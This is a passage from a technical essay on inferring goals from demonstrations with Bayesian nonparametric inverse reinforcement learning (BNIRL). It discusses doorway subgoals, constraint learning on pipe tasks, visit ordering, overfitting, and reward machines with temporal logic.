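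The experiments are weaker evidence about what demonstrators want. The participants knew the three possible goals, and the researchers had told them that the aliens were moving towards goals, so they could not answer that an alien was just wandering. The aliens also had no real intentions to check the participants' answers against. A robot that works beside people may still benefit from interpreting movement the way they do.

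The models in these experiments also avoid one of the problems with BNIRL's likelihood. They replace the discounted reward at the goal with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. When the agent is *d* steps from the goal in a corridor, stepping towards it has a value of −*d*, staying has a value of −(*d* + 1), and stepping away has a value of −(*d* + 2). The distance cancels in the softmax, so with β = 2 the agent steps towards the goal with a probability of 0.87 at any distance. The values need no rescaling, and adding a very bad action doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

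### Wanted places and places on the way

A detour to a place is good evidence that someone wants to be there. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* tests how people use such evidence. In the experiment, warehouse workers collect a list of items on their way to a destination. They may pick up other items only if doing so adds no steps. For each of 22 jobs, 29 people saw eight paths and inferred which lists of items the job had.

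The predictions of the model in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* correlated with people's answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately. In one job, every path detoured to item 5. People and the model inferred that only this item was on the list, although every path passed others too. In another job, every path was an efficient route to the destination, so there were no detours to learn from. People and the model still found the two correct lists, because the workers had passed the same items too often for a coincidence.

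Suppose six equally short routes lead to a destination and only one passes a certain item. A worker who doesn't need the item takes that route one time in six. If the worker takes it on eight trips out of eight, the odds that they need the item, rather than pass it by coincidence, increase by a factor of 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. For a doorway that every route crosses, the corresponding factor is 1⁸, which is 1, so walking through it is no evidence that people want to be there, however often they do it.

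BNIRL can nevertheless infer a subgoal in the doorway. Suppose five people walk from a kitchen through the same doorway to five different places beyond it, each taking five steps to the doorway and five more to the destination. One explanation has five groups of ten moves, one for each destination. The other has a group of 25 moves towards the doorway and five groups of five moves towards the destinations. We can give BNIRL the normalised likelihood, so that both explain the moves equally well. With η = 1, the CRP makes the second division

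24! × (4!)⁵ / (9!)⁵ ≈ 785

times as probable as the first. The second explanation also needs a sixth subgoal. If there are 50 equally likely candidate cells, this divides its probability by 50, but it is still 16 times as probable as the explanation without the doorway.

With only one of the five recordings, the result is the opposite. Splitting ten moves into two groups of five makes the partition 630 times less probable, and the extra subgoal lowers the probability by another factor of 50. More recordings therefore make a meaningless doorway look important, because the CRP gives large groups a higher probability and the first five moves of every recording can share a group. The ordinary softmax strengthens the effect, since it favours near targets as well as passages.

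People do intend to go through the doorway as a means of getting to the other room, so it is reasonable to call it a subgoal, but a means can be replaced. If somebody opens a second door closer to the destination, a person will use it, while a robot that follows the waypoints will still go to the old one.

BNIRL can make a worse mistake when its model leaves out an obstacle. Suppose someone walking east along a street passes on the north side of a puddle that isn't in the model. BNIRL would probably infer one subgoal north of the puddle and another at the end of the street. A robot that starts directly south of the puddle would then drive through it to reach the first subgoal.

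The subgoal reward is zero everywhere except at the subgoal, so it can't make the puddle worse than dry ground. An ordinary weighted reward can combine a penalty for the puddle with a larger reward at the end of the street, which would explain the detour and also predict the right route from the south. Subgoals can do the same only if the model of how actions change the state already includes the puddle, for instance as an obstacle. The detour is then the best route to the end of the street, so one subgoal is enough.

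### Goals that are not places

A subgoal can be a speed as well as a place if the state includes speed. A reward at two metres per second then gives the agent a reason to hold that speed for as long as it can. GPSRL represented a drifting turn in a similar way. When the state contains only positions, BNIRL will explain the same driving as an attempt to reach a place further along the road, and may predict any speed that gets the car there.

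Combining a condition with a destination is harder. Suppose someone walks to a door while keeping one metre from a curved wall. A feature subgoal of "one metre from the wall" gives the same value to walking on, walking back and standing still, because all three keep the distance. A subgoal at the door gives a direction but no reason to keep the distance, so the best route may cut the corner. BNIRL can place several subgoals along the curve, but their positions won't adjust to a wall with a different shape in the next room.

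Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each group of moves a set of constraints as well as a subgoal. For a feature *f*, such as the distance from the wall, their method computes the average value f̄ over the moves in the group. The constraint then allows only states with

|f(s) − f̄| ≤ ζ,

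where the researchers choose ζ by trial. The planner rules out every transition into a forbidden state and finds the best way to the subgoal through the remaining ones. The Gibbs sampler infers the groups, the subgoals, and where the constraints apply from a single demonstration.

In one test, an agent had to follow a semicircular wall at a constant distance. BNIRL and the constraint method both found two subgoals, but only the constraint method's path kept the distance. BNIRL came closer to the demonstrated path when a larger η gave it more subgoals. In another test, the researchers trained both methods on one winding passage and tested them on 1,000 randomly shaped ones. On average, the constraint method stayed closer to the middle of the passage than BNIRL did with either 2 or 16 subgoals.

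The harder task was moving a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one simulated demonstration on a straight pipe, and a trajectory optimiser turned the result into a continuous movement. These are the numbers of successes from 100 random starting poses on each pipe:

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
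| Maximum entropy | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The ranges come from two settings of η. BNIRL failed on every bent pipe with both settings, whether it had a few subgoals or about 17. A demonstration on a straight pipe doesn't show where another pipe bends, so adding waypoints doesn't help. The constraint "stay aligned with the pipe" applies to any pipe, and two subgoals with such constraints were enough. A real robot arm also passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard, though Park and colleagues give no success rates for the arm.

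This is strong evidence that a list of places leaves out something important about these tasks. It is weaker evidence that a robot can discover the missing part by itself, because the researchers supplied features, such as alignment with the pipe's centre line, that nearly describe the task.

To save computation, the method treats either all the features that stayed consistent within a group as constraints, or none of them. Given a feature for being in the puddle, the robot could learn to stay out of it. But if there is also a feature for being on grass, and the demonstrator happened never to step on any, the same rule would keep the robot off the grass. Each constraint also limits a feature from both above and below, so if someone who must stay at least a metre from a wall happens to walk two metres from it, the robot will learn to stay about two metres away.

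Some goals depend on what another agent wants. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) model how people infer from movements whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for example in getting up a hill. If the helper pushes the other agent to the top, BNIRL can put a subgoal at the top. The next time, the other agent may want to go down. An observer who understood that the first agent was helping will expect it to help the other agent down, but the subgoal predicts another push uphill.

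The subgoal images in *π0.7* represent much more than a position, but they still cannot specify a distance to keep along the way or an intention to help the other agent get whatever it wants.

### The order of the visits

Following the demonstrated order is sensible when each stage makes the next one possible. For example, a robot has to open a drawer before it can put a bowl inside. But the waypoint method also copies the order when it was only convenient.

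Suppose a demonstrator has to visit A and B, ten cells apart in a corridor, in either order. They start near A and visit it first. A robot that follows the same order, but starts between the two and one cell from B, walks nine cells to A and ten back to B, 19 steps in all. The other order would take 11.

More demonstrations show that both orders occur, but a table of transition probabilities can't represent what they have in common. If half the recordings go from A to B and half from B to A, then after visiting either place, the robot is equally likely to go to the other place or end the run. A robot that follows these probabilities will stop after one place in half its runs, visit each place exactly once in a quarter, and go back to a place it has already visited in the remaining quarter.

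The warehouse experiment can't show whether people treat order as part of an intention. Its model gives a path a probability of zero if the worker doesn't reach the subgoals in the specified order. However, the items were in three rows, with at most one item per row on each list, and the workers could move only up, left and right, so the layout fixed the order.

The fixed order also causes trouble when a waypoint becomes blocked. Park and colleagues' method keeps a subgoal active until the agent reaches it. If someone parks a trolley on that spot and the robot has to plan again, no plan can collect the reward. Every action then has the same Q-value, zero, so the softmax and the normalised likelihood both choose at random. Willibald and Lee's 2025 method moves on once the robot is inside a region around the subgoal, which helps only if the trolley leaves part of that region clear.

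A person would walk round the trolley if the spot was just on the way, but might move it if they needed something underneath. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, use an inferred goal to predict what an agent will do when the constraints of its environment change. This works if the inferred goal is the agent's actual aim, because a new plan can then reach it by a different route. A chain of waypoints doesn't record which subgoals are means to others, so it doesn't show which ones the robot may skip.

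### A subgoal for every cell

These mistakes may not show up in the data used for learning. Šošić and colleagues mention the extreme case in which every cell has its own subgoal. If moves never fail and each action leads to a different cell, subgoals chosen this way can reproduce any fixed rule that assigns an action to each cell.

The rule need not have any purpose. Someone could roll a die once for each cell to choose a direction, then always follow those directions. One subgoal per cell would predict every move, so a good fit alone is no evidence that the demonstrator had any subgoals.

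Michini and How answer that the CRP limits the number of groups and so produces an economical explanation. This holds in the extreme case, where each move has its own group. With 20 moves, four possible actions, 400 candidate cells and η = 1, 20 groups of one move are more than 10⁶⁶ times less probable than a single group before considering the actions. With the normalised likelihood and β = 3, even the least probable action has a probability of at least 0.016, so the extra subgoals can't raise the likelihood by more than a factor of 10³⁶, which is too little to make up the difference.

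The prior can still allow a small number of invented subgoals. Suppose someone in the middle of an open grid moves at random, going up or right ten times and down or left ten times. A subgoal in the top right corner makes every move up or right optimal, and one in the bottom left corner makes every move down or left optimal. Together, these two subgoals can explain any walk in the middle of the grid.

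If all 20 moves belong to one group with a subgoal in the top right corner, ten of them are mistakes. Each mistake would be e³ times as probable with a subgoal in the opposite corner, so adding that subgoal raises the likelihood by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. The CRP and the choice among 400 candidates reduce this advantage by a factor of about 370 million. The explanation with two subgoals is still 29,000 times as probable as the one with one subgoal, although the person had no goal.

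The prior therefore limits how many subgoals the method infers, but with β fixed at 3 the model cannot represent someone who has none. Allowing β = 0, which stands for random choice, would help, because random choice is about seven million times as probable as this particular explanation with two subgoals. But this would help only with random behaviour. Someone who avoids a puddle is not choosing at random, and the comparison would still favour subgoals if random choice were the only alternative.

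Predicting new situations is a better test than fitting old ones. BNIRL, for example, had 100 successes on the straight pipe but none on the others. The competing explanations must also predict different behaviour in the new situation. Testing on unvisited states alone is not enough, because ddBNIRL-S made good predictions there even when the demonstrator was weighing many rewards. One could start the robot south of the puddle, open a second door or block a waypoint, then compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's in the same situation.

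### Adding memory and logic

Michini and How mention that a single reward could explain their loop if it included temporal elements. The reward machines that Topper and colleagues infer from behaviour can express such a reward. A machine for visiting A and B in either order needs four internal states: nothing visited, only A visited, only B visited, and both visited. The agent receives a reward when the machine enters the last state. It plans using both its current cell and the machine's state, and starts with whichever place makes the whole trip shorter.

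Temporal logic describes such tasks by formulas that are true or false of a whole path. F means "at some point", G means "always", and U means "until". The symbols ∧ and ¬ stand for "and" and "not". With *d* for the distance from a wall in metres, the hard cases become:

| Intention | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit A and B in either order | F A ∧ F B |
| Visit A, and B at some later point | F (A ∧ F B) |
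| Reach the end and stay out of the puddle | F end ∧ G ¬puddle |
| Keep about a metre from the wall up to the door | (0.9 ≤ d ≤ 1.1) U door |

These formulas express what the chain of waypoints left out, but a learner still has to choose among them. A recording in which someone visits A and then B fits both the fixed-order and the either-order formula. Suppose the person starts exactly halfway between A and B. Under the either-order formula, they have no reason to prefer A, so they go there first half the time. Under the fixed-order formula, a reliable demonstrator always goes to A first. Ten recordings from this starting point in which the person goes to A first therefore make the fixed order about 1,000 times as probable as the either order, assuming equal priors. If the demonstrator always starts close to A, both formulas predict the same behaviour, so even a thousand recordings would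 not distinguish them.

The doorway is a problem here too, because a learner that collects formulas true of all the demonstrations will include "at some point, be in the doorway", which is true of every recording from the kitchen. To leave it out, the learner has to account for how often the formula would have been true anyway, as in the warehouse calculation.

Unlike rewards, a true-or-false formula also can't express how much better one path is than another. It can forbid the puddle, but it can't express that a detour of two metres is worthwhile and one of two kilometres isn't. If A is blocked, every possible path makes "visit A and B" false, so the formula alone gives the robot no reason to visit B. Combining a reward machine with ordinary rewards and penalties allows such trade-offs, but requires inferring more numbers.

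Memory can be necessary even for a task without stages. Suppose a guard may patrol a ring-shaped corridor by going clockwise everywhere or anticlockwise everywhere, but must not turn back. A reward that depends only on the current cell and action cannot make these two policies and no others optimal.

A policy is optimal from every cell if it always takes an action with the highest Q-value. If both patrols are optimal, both directions must have the highest Q-value in every cell. Any mixture of the two is then also optimal, including one that goes clockwise in one cell and anticlockwise in the next, which makes the guard walk back and forth between those two cells forever. So no such reward can express the guard's instructions. Adding the direction of the last step to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalize turning back.
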